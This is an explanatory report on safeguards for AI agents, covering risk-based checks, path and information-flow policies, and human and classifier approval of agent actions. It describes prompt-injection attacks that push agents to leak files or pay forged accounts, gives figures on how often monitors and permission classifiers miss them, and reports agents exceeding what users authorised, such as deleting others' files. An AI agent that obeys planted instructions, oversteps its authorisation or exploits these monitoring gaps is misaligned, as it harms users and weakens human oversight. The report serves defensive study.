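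The main comparison has four options for handling an action. The action can run directly, run after verification (for example, by a second language model), run first in a sandbox (an isolated environment where mistakes have no outside effect), or wait for a person's approval. The sandbox is available only for reversible changes, and approval only for irreversible actions with an estimated consequence of at least 0.55.

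With λ = 0.02 and μ = 0.015, and a 20% chance of error throughout, the totals for three actions are as follows.

| Check | γ | k | q | Lookup, c = 0.02 | Reversible edit, c = 0.5 | Transfer, c = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | **0.0040** | 0.1000 | 0.1900 |
| Verification | 0.42 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.0217 | 0.0620 | 0.0998 |
| Sandbox | 0.15 | 1.6 | 0.04 | – | **0.0476** | – |
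| Human approval | 0.04 | 2.2 | 0.65 | – | – | **0.0614** |

Zhang, Shen and colleagues give only three values of q for the four options. The table uses an assumed value of 0 for both direct execution and verification, but any other assignment of the three values would lead to the same choices.

The lookup runs without a check because any check would cost more than the harm it could prevent. The edit goes to the sandbox, where the remaining harm of 0.015 and the cost of 0.0326 add up to 0.0476. The transfer goes to a person for approval, which costs 0.0538 but reduces the expected harm from 0.19 to 0.0076. A rule based only on the probability of error would treat all three actions the same way.

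The choice also depends on which checks are available. If a sandbox were an option for the transfer, its total would be 0.0611, slightly less than the total for approval. But rehearsing a transfer in a sandbox doesn't make the real one reversible.

### When errors are rare

The choices are easy at a 20% chance of error, but they change when errors are less likely. With the same constants, the transfer would go to verification instead of approval if its chance of error were below about 9.3%, and below 3.6% it would run without a check. The invoice company's agent sends one payment in 100,000 (0.001%) to the wrong account, so CASEL would release every transfer unchecked.

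This happens partly because the published constants make checking very expensive. Verification costs 0.02, or 2% of the worst possible loss. If the worst loss is $50,000, that is $1,000 for each check. A company would have to replace these constants with its own costs. Suppose an approval takes $2 of an employee's time and stops 96% of errors. On a $40,000 payment, it pays for itself if the chance of error is above

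$2 ÷ (0.96 × $40,000), or about 1 in 19,200.

The company may not know which side of that line it is on, since 3,000 test payments without an error rule out only error rates above about 1 in 1,000. Each approval prevents an expected loss of $38.40 if the rate is 1 in 1,000, but 38 cents if it is 1 in 100,000. The cautious choice is to assume the upper limit, which here supports requiring approval.

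CASEL's authors also added a rule that limits the average harm of directly executed actions, with a statistical guarantee. It requires

observed average harm + √(ln(K/δ)/(2n)) ≤ ε,

where ε is the limit, n is the number of past actions that would have run directly, K is the number of thresholds the company tries and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee is false. With K = 20, δ = 0.1 and about 27,600 such actions, the square root is about 0.01. Even a perfect record could not support a limit below that. On a scale where 1 means $50,000, 0.01 is an average loss of $500 per action. A limit of $50 would take at least 2.6 million past actions. The formula is sound if those actions are independent and representative, but it is too loose to be much use for rare, expensive errors.

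### Results in simulation

Zhang, Shen and colleagues tested CASEL on simulated tasks of 20 actions each, running 6,000 tasks in each of 20 repetitions. The actions were 58% read-only, 28% reversible and 14% irreversible. A task counted as harmful if at least one action with a consequence of 0.45 or more went wrong. Every rule in this table used the same amount of computing, except the baseline without checks.

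| Rule for assigning checks | Harmful tasks | Average harm per task | Actions needing approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 32.76% | 0.428 | 0% |
| Highest probability of error first | 14.75% | 0.184 | 6.9% |
| CASEL | 7.02% | 0.123 | 8.7% |
| Highest probability × consequence first | 5.82% | 0.120 | 12.6% |
| Highest consequence first | 4.38% | 0.136 | 13.8% |
| CASEL with verification only | 15.53% | 0.194 | 0% |
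| CASEL with a risk budget | 11.82% | 0.167 | 4.3% |

CASEL cut harmful tasks by more than half compared with a rule based on the probability of error. But it completed slightly fewer tasks without any error (47.0% against 48.8%), because it used fewer checks on minor mistakes.

The simpler rules that use consequence prevented serious harm at least as well as CASEL, so CASEL's main advantage is that it saves people's time. One such rule multiplies probability by consequence and gives the highest-ranked actions the strongest check available. It reduced harmful tasks to 5.82% but needed 45% more approvals than CASEL. Only irreversible actions could go to a person, and CASEL sent about 62% of them for approval, compared with about 90% under the simpler rule. At those rates, the invoice company's employees would have to approve roughly 5,000 actions a day with CASEL or 7,200 with the simpler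 rule.

Ranking by consequence alone produced the fewest harmful tasks, although average harm was higher because more small errors got through. It also doesn't require estimating the probability of error, which may justify the extra approvals for an organisation that can't measure its agents' rare failures.

The version without reversibility-aware routing did much worse, with 15.53% of tasks harmful. Zhang, Shen and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement comes from matching the check to the action's reversibility. But the version without routing could use only verification, so it also lost the two strongest checks. Verifying every action still left 15.47% of tasks harmful. The comparison shows that the stronger checks matter in this simulation, but not how much of the benefit comes from assigning them by reversibility class.

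The risk budget added up the estimated harm, p × c, of the actions that had run directly. Once the total would have passed 0.08, further actions needed a check. The share of harmful tasks rose to 11.82% because the budget tended to run out late in a task and force checks on low-risk actions, which left less computing for dangerous ones. The estimates were also too low on 54% of the steps that ran directly. A spending limit doesn't have these problems in the same way because it counts actual money instead of estimated risk, so the result is poor evidence against the kind of limit that would have stopped the accounting agent.

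A separate test covered unclear requests. In 10% of actions, some of the user's intent was missing, so an action could be wrong even if the agent carried it out correctly. When CASEL could ask the user to clarify, harmful tasks fell from 19.1% to 8.4%. Verification and the sandbox could not fix these errors, because neither supplies the missing information.

### Assumed effectiveness

In the simulation, Zhang, Shen and colleagues assumed that verification removes 58% of errors, a sandbox 85% and human approval 96%, and that a clarifying question removes 95% of the errors caused by missing intent. They did not measure these rates, so the results compare ways of assigning checks only under those assumptions and don't predict how much harm CASEL would prevent in a real company.

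The results depend heavily on these figures. When the researchers halved the effectiveness of every check, CASEL's share of harmful tasks tripled to 21.0%. Halving its estimates of probability raised the share to 16.6%, and halving its estimates of consequence raised it to 18.8%. CASEL still did better than the rule based on probability of error in all three tests, so the ranking of those two rules is more dependable than the percentages. But estimates for rare failures could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more, a much larger error than any the researchers tested.

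The simulated agents also made far more mistakes than the invoice company's. Only 29.5% of unchecked tasks were free of errors, which implies that about 6% of actions were wrong if errors were independent. A check that catches most of these common errors may still miss rare ones, especially if a skilful forgery deceives both the agent and the person approving the payment.

A company can replace the assumed figures with its own measurements. It could insert known errors among its agents' proposed actions, ensure that none of these errors can run, and count how many each check catches. The errors should include subtle ones, such as forged bank details and edits that trigger deployments, because testing only obvious mistakes would make every check look better than it is.

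## Rules that check an action before it runs

A company can set rules in advance for what its agents may do and have software check every proposed action against them, so that neither a person nor a second AI model has to judge each one.

Suppose the invoice company lets its agent query the supplier database and email suppliers, since the agent needs both to do its job. The agent looks up every supplier's bank details and negotiated prices, then emails the whole table to one supplier. The company had permitted both the query and the email, and the leak results only from combining them.

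### Instructions, permissions and path policies

The company could instruct the model never to send confidential data outside, but Kaptein and colleagues point out that such an instruction makes bad paths less likely without blocking any of them. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running GPT-4.1-mini to summarise an outside document that contained planted instructions to send out top-secret files. The agent sent the files in all five trials with a written instruction against leaking data, and in none of 15 trials with enforced rules. The result shows that a model can violate a written instruction, but five trials on a small, older model are little evidence of how often a current one would.

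Permissions are a barrier, but withholding one blocks a whole category of action. An agent without permission to send email can't leak the table by email, but it also can't email a supplier about a missing reference.

Narrower permissions help if the software enforces them as written. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a user who allows an agent to send one summary to one person, Alice. If the system turns this into a general credential for sending mail, the mail service can check the credential correctly and still deliver anything to anyone. The paper also notes that permissions can fit an agent's plan exactly and still be too broad for the task. For example, an agent that plans to send records to an outside analysis service needs permission to disclose them, but it may not need the service if it can do the analysis locally.

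A path policy leaves both actions available and blocks the harmful sequence. Palumbo and colleagues write theirs in Datalog, a language for database queries:

Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).

The rule blocks an action if it sends something outside, was influenced by untrusted material, and carries sensitive data. The software, FORGE, records which messages and tool results could have influenced each action, so it can apply the last two conditions even when the material or data passed through any number of intermediate steps. The rule is aimed at attacks, because it blocks only actions influenced by untrusted material. If the invoice agent had read only the company's own database before emailing the table by mistake, the rule would let the email through. Dropping the condition about untrusted material would catch the mistake, but it would also block many legitimate emails.

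### Kaptein and colleagues' policy function

Kaptein and colleagues describe all such rules with one function. Each policy j takes four inputs and returns a number from 0 to 1:

πⱼ(A, Pᵢ, s*, Σ) → [0, 1].

A is the agent's identity and registered details, Pᵢ is its path so far, and s* is the proposed action with its inputs. Σ is a record shared across the organisation's agents, for example of which agents have read which kinds of data. The output is the probability that running s* would violate the policy. The same inputs must always give the same output, so that an auditor can reproduce a decision from the stored record. An ordinary permission is a special case that uses only A and the type of action. A written instruction doesn't fit the function because it doesn't evaluate anything.

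Three of their example policies apply to the leaked table or to cases like it:

- The data-export policy gives each source of data a sensitivity level and keeps track of the highest level the agent has read. If s* sends data outside, the policy returns that level divided by the maximum level. Otherwise it returns 0.
- The approval policy returns 1 if a high-risk agent proposes an external action and its path contains no approval by a person.
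- The information-barrier policy returns 1 if an agent has accessed data on one side of a barrier and s* involves the other side. In a bank, for instance, an agent that has read about a pending deal might delegate work to an agent on the trading side. Neither agent's path alone would reveal the problem, so this policy needs Σ.

A company would need to refine these simple definitions. The data-export policy is too strict because it scores an email by what the agent has read rather than what the email contains. If bank details are level 3 out of 5, every outside email after the query scores 0.6, even one that only thanks the supplier. The approval policy is too lenient, since one approval early in the path satisfies it for every later external action.

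### Combining the scores

When several policies apply, Kaptein and colleagues combine their outputs into a violation score for the step:

vᵢ = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ).

Another of their policies limits the length of a path, with a score that rises steadily to 1 at a maximum number of steps. Suppose the maximum is 120 and the agent proposes its email at step 60. The length policy returns 0.5 and the data-export policy returns 0.6, so

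v = 1 − (1 − 0.6)(1 − 0.5) = 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

Kaptein and colleagues call this the probability that the action violates at least one policy, which is true only if the two violations are independent. The true probability would be 0.6 if the less likely violation happened only when the other one did, and 1 if the two overlapped as little as possible. Independence is doubtful here because an agent that has taken more steps has usually read more data, which raises both scores.

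The lack of calibration is a worse problem. If the score of 0.6 were calibrated, about 60% of such actions would be violations, but this 0.6 means only that someone rated bank details 3 on a five-point scale. The 0.5 is even further from a probability, since an email at step 60 does not break a limit of 120 steps. If the agent had sent the same email at step 12, the combined score would have been 0.64. A company that blocked everything above 0.7 would stop the late email and allow the early one, although both leak the same table.

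Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has enough labelled records to calibrate these scores, and that the system they describe treats them as severity ratings. They also warn that many small scores can combine into a large one. For example, twenty policies that each return 0.05 give a combined score of 0.64. They recommend first running a new policy in a mode that only records what it would have done, and then letting it block actions.

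These problems disappear when every policy returns only 0 or 1. The formula then returns 1 if any policy does, and 0 otherwise, however the policies are related. Kaptein and colleagues expect most real policies to be of this kind, so the product formula matters less than its place in the framework suggests. For policies that need probabilities, *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) attaches the probabilities to individual facts in the agent's record and tracks those facts through the rules. In principle, this avoids counting the same fact twice when two rules depend on it.

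### A risk limit for the whole organisation

A score leads to one of three outcomes: the action runs, the system pauses the agent to add guidance or ask a person, or the system blocks the action and ends the task. The organisation chooses the thresholds so that its agents complete as much useful work as possible while

E[Σ v_T] ≤ B.

The sum runs over all current tasks, v_T is the violation score at a task's last step, and B is the organisation's risk budget. If B is 0.1, the organisation accepts an expected 0.1 violating tasks at any moment. If useful work were not weighed against this risk, the best policy would be to block everything.

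The limit works only if the scores are calibrated. With B at 0.1, a single task that ended with the 0.6 email would use six times the budget for the whole company. The limit can also miss a violation because it uses the last step's score. If the agent sends the email and then marks the task as complete, the data-export policy scores that final step 0, and the leak drops out of the total. Recording the highest score on the path would avoid this. The limit also counts a leaked price list and a misdirected $40,000 payment equally, although Kaptein and colleagues say an organisation could add the cost of each violation. They do not specify which tasks to stop when the budget runs out.

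The paper reports no experiments, as its authors state. Two of them work at Kyvvu, the company whose product is the example implementation. The framework helps work out what information a rule needs, but evidence that path policies work has to come from elsewhere.

### Measured effects of path policies

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) compares a rule about an action with a rule about its history. It applies both to existing records from AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the material agents read. In two of the banking runs, the agent makes the same three calls to read the inbox, look up past transactions and send money. In the legitimate run, the money goes to a supplier whose account number appears in the transactions. In the other, it goes to an account number that appears only in an email. The payment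 call alone doesn't show which run is legitimate.

| Rule for bank transfers | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flag every transfer that nobody has approved | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Flag transfers to payees not in earlier account data | 70.0% | 24.0% |

The benchmark's records contain no approvals, so the first rule flags every transfer. The second rule, which adds the payee's history, cut false alarms almost in half but raised the miss rate from 20.8% to 30.0%. There were only 25 harmless runs, so the second rule's true false alarm rate could be from about 12% to 43%. The reduction itself is more certain, because the second rule flags only a subset of the transfers the first rule flags and so cannot add false alarms. It removed 75 false alarms across 700 harmless banking runs by many models.

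Neither rule would be good enough to run unattended. At a false alarm rate of 24%, a company with 1,000 payment tasks a day would interrupt about 240 harmless ones. Kekatos and colleagues also found that a payee's history is useful only if outsiders can't write to it. Building the history only from answers to the agent's own lookups made it trustworthy without reducing detection or adding false alarms.

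Kekatos and colleagues worked from old records, so they could not measure how agents respond to a block. Palumbo and colleagues ran live agents on AgentDojo, and in each case they also repeated the user's request to the model as a reminder of its task.

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder only | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
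| Reminder and path policy | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |
| Reminder and information-flow policy | About the same as the path policy | 33.2% | 34.4% |

The path policy stopped most of the attacks, but the agents completed about a quarter fewer harmless tasks. One likely reason is that FORGE treats every message in a model's history as a possible influence on its next output, so the model's actions stay tainted after it reads one untrusted document. Missing a real influence would be more dangerous than assuming one that isn't there.

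Enforcing rules doesn't always lower an agent's task completion rate. In a test of airline and retail customer service, Palumbo and colleagues turned the companies' written policies into enforced rules and kept the written policies in place. Task success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the retailer. When their system, FORGE, blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason, so the agent can correct itself. This works when the block is due to a missing confirmation or an ineligible refund, but an agent blocked because it has read an untrusted document can't correct that.

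Models seem to respond to this kind of correction. In *AgentLTL* (2026), after a call broke a rule about the order or number of calls, models repeated the same call on the next turn less than 1.1% of the time. That figure leaves out later repeats and doesn't show whether what the models did instead was safer. Some models also made six to ten extra calls per task.

A company can also list what is allowed instead of what is forbidden. *Sapien* (2026) permits a call only if the calls so far, plus the new one, could be the start of an approved sequence. This blocks any sequence that nobody thought of, whether dangerous or harmless, so it suits a fixed procedure such as paying an invoice better than open-ended research. *VIGIL* (2026) adds conditions on order and history to the familiar form of a permission rule.

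A system can read the path without being a path policy in this sense. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (Deng, 2026) describes Governor, a system that detects patterns in the path, such as planning, exploring and planning again, and then adds a corrective prompt. It does not block any actions. Task success was 6.2 percentage points higher after Deng introduced Governor, but Deng did not measure harm.

### Tracking where information goes

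The data-export policy treats everything the agent does after reading bank details as sensitive. Information-flow tracking is meant to be more precise because it labels the data itself. *SPA* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of label. Confidentiality labels specify who may receive a piece of information, so they can keep bank details out of an email. Integrity labels specify how far to trust the information, so they can prevent a stranger's email from determining where a payment goes.

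CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) combines this tracking with splitting the work between two language models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains the design. One model receives the user's request but no untrusted data, and writes a short program for the whole task. For an invoice, the program might read the document, extract an account number and an amount, and make the payment. The second model extracts these values but can't call any tools. Separate software runs the program, records where each value came from, and checks a policy before each tool call.

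Instructions hidden in the invoice can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never read the invoice. The invoice can still affect the values the program uses. If it contains a forged account number, the program will pay that account unless the payment tool has a policy against account numbers taken from outside documents. *SPA* notes that CaMeL's guarantees therefore depend on someone writing a correct and complete policy for each tool.

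Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on 112 multi-step professional tasks, in which one agent delegated work to four others. CaMeL reduced task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One difficulty is that the first model must write its program before the tools have returned any results. The tests used no tool policies, so the drop in task success comes only from separating the two models, and real policies would probably increase it.

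On a separate set of tests with planted instructions, CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. The remaining attacks succeeded because text that one agent treated as data reached another agent as an instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues' version, multi-CaMeL, keeps instructions and data in separate channels between agents, and no attack succeeded against it. It lowered the two strongest models' task success by less than one point more than CaMeL did.

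The average of 12.9% comes mostly from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without protection, attacks succeeded 1.5% of the time against Fable 5 and never in 949 attempts against GPT-5.5. On these figures, a company using one of the strongest models would complete many fewer tasks to prevent very few attacks. But the benchmark's attacks are fixed, and Peters-Gill and colleagues cite large-scale tests in which attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every leading model. CaMeL's separation doesn't depend on the model detecting an attack, so it is more attractive for protecting a payment than a draft report.

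### Labels that spread

Labels tend to accumulate. If an agent combines a confidential document with a public one, the result is confidential, as is everything the agent later bases on it. Eventually the system blocks harmless steps, a problem known as label creep.

In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how much a better arrangement of agents could reduce label creep. They gave five agents tasks of 20 tool calls and measured the share of calls that added a sensitive label or ran under one. With four sensitive calls per task, this share was about five percentage points higher when all messages went through a central agent than when agents could contact each other directly. Spreading the work over more agents also helped, but the number of connections to monitor rose quickly, from 10 among five fully connected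 agents to 190 among twenty. Keeping the sensitive tools with a few agents helped too. None of these designs prevented label creep, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a controlled way to remove labels. Their simulation used no language models and assumed that labels always spread, so it can compare designs but can't predict how many real tasks would fail.

One response is to attach fewer labels. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs affect a tool call and keeps only their labels. It kept the labels in almost all the cases that involved an attack, but wrongly dropping a label removes the protection without warning.

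Another is to keep every label but give the agent a way to continue after a block. In the system that Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) present in *APPA*, a label is a pair (R, t), where R is the set of people who may read the information and t is its level of trust. Combining two pieces of information gives

(R₁, t₁) ∧ (R₂, t₂) = (R₁ ∩ R₂, min(t₁, t₂)).

Suppose a company trusts its ledger, which the accounts staff and the auditor may read, but doesn't trust a supplier's email, which the accounts staff and that supplier may read. Anything based on both is untrusted, and only the accounts staff may read it. Once the agent has read both, it could no longer reply to the supplier, even to confirm an invoice number.

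APPA therefore lets the agent open the supplier's email in a temporary copy of its session. The copy returns only an answer in a format fixed beforehand, such as a number or a choice from a list, and the system then discards the copy. The email's text never enters the main session. The answer could still be wrong, so the company must decide whether to trust it. A person or an automated authority can also allow one specific blocked action without loosening the rules for later actions.

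Some tools read and send data in a single call. In one of Kravchenko and colleagues' tests, a tool reads a confidential ledger and emails it out. Checking only the labels the agent holds before the call would miss this leak, so APPA works out the label the call would produce and checks that instead.

On Kravchenko and colleagues' 20 office tasks, three models completed 88% to 90% of runs under APPA, compared with 90% to 92.5% in versions that enforced nothing. Removing the temporary copies cut one model's completion rate from 88% to 56.5%. On a second benchmark of 24 tasks, completion under APPA ranged from 64.2% to 76.7%. No attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. If those runs were independent, the rule of three would put the attack success rate below about 0.2%. But the runs repeat only 44 task designs, and if the repeats add no information, the upper bound is 6.6%.

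*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) also improves on CaMeL's completion rate with a system called ELBA, which lets the model that reads untrusted data keep using tools, subject to its labels. When both systems enforced policies, ELBA completed roughly twice as many of AgentDojo's Slack tasks as CaMeL. These results suggest that much of the drop in task completion under information-flow tracking comes from how a system responds to a block. They don't show that the drop has been eliminated, because Kravchenko and colleagues wrote policies for a few dozen known tasks, and a real company would have to write them for work it hasn't seen yet.

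### Checking whether a command is valid

A much simpler kind of rule checks whether an action is well formed, without using any history. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested this on shell commands, the typed instructions agents use to run programs and change files. The checker confirms that the command's syntax is correct, that the program exists on the computer, and that the program's help text lists the options used. It needs no language model and typically takes under three milliseconds.

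Althoubi ran it on 1,986 valid commands and 7,944 that he had made invalid in known ways.

| Checks used | Invalid commands caught | Valid commands flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax and program name | 50.0% | 0% |
| All three | 95.8% | 10.0% |
| All three, ignoring unclear options | 95.8% | 7.0% |

Every false alarm came from a real option that the checker missed in the help text. Ignoring one ambiguous form of option removed some false alarms without letting more errors through, but only because none of the invalid test commands used that form.

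Four out of five commands in the test were invalid, far more than a working agent would produce. If 100 of an agent's 10,000 commands were invalid, the full checker would catch about 96 of them and flag 990 valid ones, so only one flag in eleven would be right. Althoubi's solution is to block commands only when they fail the syntax or program check, and to warn the agent about doubtful options. The invalid commands were also artificial, and the only real commands he tried were 42 from a Claude model, all valid. The share of agents' actual mistakes that the checker would catch is therefore unknown.

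A companion test on file edits is closer to the invoice company's risks. When the file had shifted by one line, edits that identified lines by number damaged it without an error message in 99.1% of cases. Edits that quoted the exact text to replace never changed the wrong place, and failed if the text wasn't there. An agent that changes a file of payment settings should therefore quote the old setting, so that the software can reject the edit if the file has changed.

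None of this shows that an action is wise. The request that deleted PocketOS's database was valid. A deterministic check can compare an action with a fact, such as the account number in a supplier's record, but someone has to choose the fact and keep it correct.

### Actions outside a rule's reach

None of these rules can govern an action that bypasses it. Palumbo and colleagues state that FORGE's guarantee holds only if FORGE intercepts every relevant action before it takes effect and its record of events is accurate. Kaptein and colleagues say their framework cannot prove the first condition and has to assume that a company has built its systems to meet it. That condition is hardest to meet for agents that write and run their own code, because a single step may contain many actions. Some outside services provide only a log afterwards, so a rule can report a violation but not prevent it.

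If a share c of dangerous actions pass through a check, and the check has a miss rate of m, the share that gets past overall is

1 − c(1 − m).

If a company's rules check 90% of dangerous actions and miss 1% of those they check, 10.9% of dangerous actions go ahead. Eliminating the misses would reduce that only to 10%, while checking 99% of dangerous actions would reduce it to about 2%. A company with good rules may therefore gain more from finding the routes its rules don't cover than from improving the rules. It must also decide what happens when the checking software fails. Kaptein and colleagues argue that agents should then stop, at least where the law requires the checks, because otherwise an outage would disable every rule at once.

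## Approval by people and by classifiers

A rule can compare an account number with a supplier's record, but it can't verify that a supplier that sends new bank details has changed banks. The usual answer is to pause the agent until a person approves the action. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that such oversight is necessary because agents' mistakes can be costly or irreversible, nobody can list every sequence of actions before deployment, and reviewing finished work doesn't reliably reveal errors.

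A pause protects the company only if the person can recognise a bad request. If the invoice agent asks to send $40,000 to a new account, the employee needs to know that the account number arrived by email that morning, and needs time to phone the supplier. The employee must also be able to refuse without being blamed for a late payment, and can't have hundreds of other requests to review that day. Most of the evidence on approval comes from coding tools that meet few of these conditions, because they ask for approval often and show little context.

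### How people answer permission prompts

Claude Code originally asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of these requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates don't prove that users were careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if one in 1,000 was dangerous.

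Many users also avoid the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Anthropic attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people receive so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

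*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reviews 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user approval contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Some reports involved both.

Experienced users move from approving each step to watching the agent and intervening. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, as summarised by the newsletter Resilient Cyber, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. This can work for a code edit, which the user can reverse, but a bank transfer may be final before anyone intervenes.

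### The study of 1,053 testers

Approval rates can't show how many dangerous requests people let through, so Anthropic had a research vendor plant some. The vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they thought was a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt never ran the dangerous command. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, a language model that decides whether an action may run.

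Testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier blocked 89%. Anthropic's published totals also give the overlap:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the study to support making auto mode the default. The design also favours the classifier in some ways. The testers had no code or data of their own at stake, which probably made them less careful. The published results give no false alarm rate for the testers or the classifier, and a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Still, the gap is too large to be due to chance, and the study is good evidence that people miss most dangerous commands when they click through prompts in this kind of setting.

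The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, although the testers who answered that many prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue can't be the main problem, however, because the testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session.

A second check may add little if it misses many of the same commands as the first. Of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, testers refused only six, or about 5%. If their errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have refused about 16. Requiring employees to approve everything the classifier allowed would have lowered the miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%.

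Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. The harm ratings also came from a language model.

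### A classifier in place of the approver

Auto mode lets read-only tools and some routine operations run without review and sends other actions to the classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. Withholding the explanations prevents the agent's arguments for an action from influencing the classifier's decision. Withholding the results keeps out most planted instructions, but it can also hide where an account number or a file name came from.

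The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it answers only yes or no and is told to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, it moves to the second stage, where it examines the same material but reasons before deciding. A blocked agent receives the reason and can look for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

Anthropic published these first results in March:

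| | Harmless actions blocked, 10,000 real calls | Dangerous actions missed, 52 real cases | Data exports missed, 1,000 synthetic attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 10,000 calls came from Anthropic employees' ordinary work. The 52 real cases were overeager actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. With so few cases, the 95% interval for the 17% miss rate runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which the classifier may miss more often.

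In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some work hasn't necessarily agreed to a particular deletion. Anthropic has since revised the classifier. In a two-week project, the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work, and Anthropic's changes lowered the miss rate from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had never received some of the test attacks, so the improvement did not come only from fitting known examples.

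OpenAI has a similar system for its agent Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stay inside a sandbox and run without review. A second agent reviews the other 720 and refuses seven. Codex finds a safer alternative for four of those and asks the user about the remaining three. In tests, the reviewer refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and approved 99.1% of real requests that users had also approved. The second figure measures the reviewer's agreement with users, whose approvals may be mistaken.

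### An 81% miss rate on ambiguous requests

The first independent test gave a far worse result. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 requests to cancel jobs, restart services, clear out stored files or delete branches of code. Each request made the user's aim clear but left out details such as exactly which items the agent could touch. Of the agent's 253 actions that changed something, 142 went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode let 115 of these 142 through, a miss rate of 81.0% (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

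Unchecked actions account for only about 11 of the 64 percentage points between this result and Anthropic's 17%. Auto mode sent 160 of the 253 actions to the classifier and let the rest run by default, but the classifier still missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions it checked.

The rest seems to come mostly from the ambiguity. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in November on newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. The permission checkers missed 54%, 93% and 80% of unauthorised actions, respectively. They also blocked authorised actions nearly as often as unauthorised ones. For example, Claude Code's checker blocked 46% of unauthorised actions and 37% of authorised ones.

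In one task, the user asks an agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The benchmark counts only the user's own files as authorised, but a checker approved deleting a colleague's. When Yang and colleagues added the restriction to the request, the checker blocked the same action. Of the 143 unauthorised actions in their test, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. A stranger reviewing the original deletion request would also have had to guess whose files were meant, although the user would probably have known.

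Yang and colleagues then added to each request a sentence stating what the agent could change, and had the checkers judge the same actions again.

| Product | Missed, original request | Missed, scope stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

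Claude Code's 67% differs from the earlier 54% because its checker can classify the same action differently from one run to the next. The checker missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 unauthorised actions in three runs.

Adding the tools' results to the original requests helped only when the checker was also told what the user had authorised. In a test given to nine models, the average miss rate stayed about the same without that scope, going from 58% to 62% when the results were added. With the scope stated, adding the results cut the rate from 9% to 2%. Some of the remaining misses were judgement calls, in which Codex's checker rated an action as poorly authorised but approved it because the likely damage seemed small.

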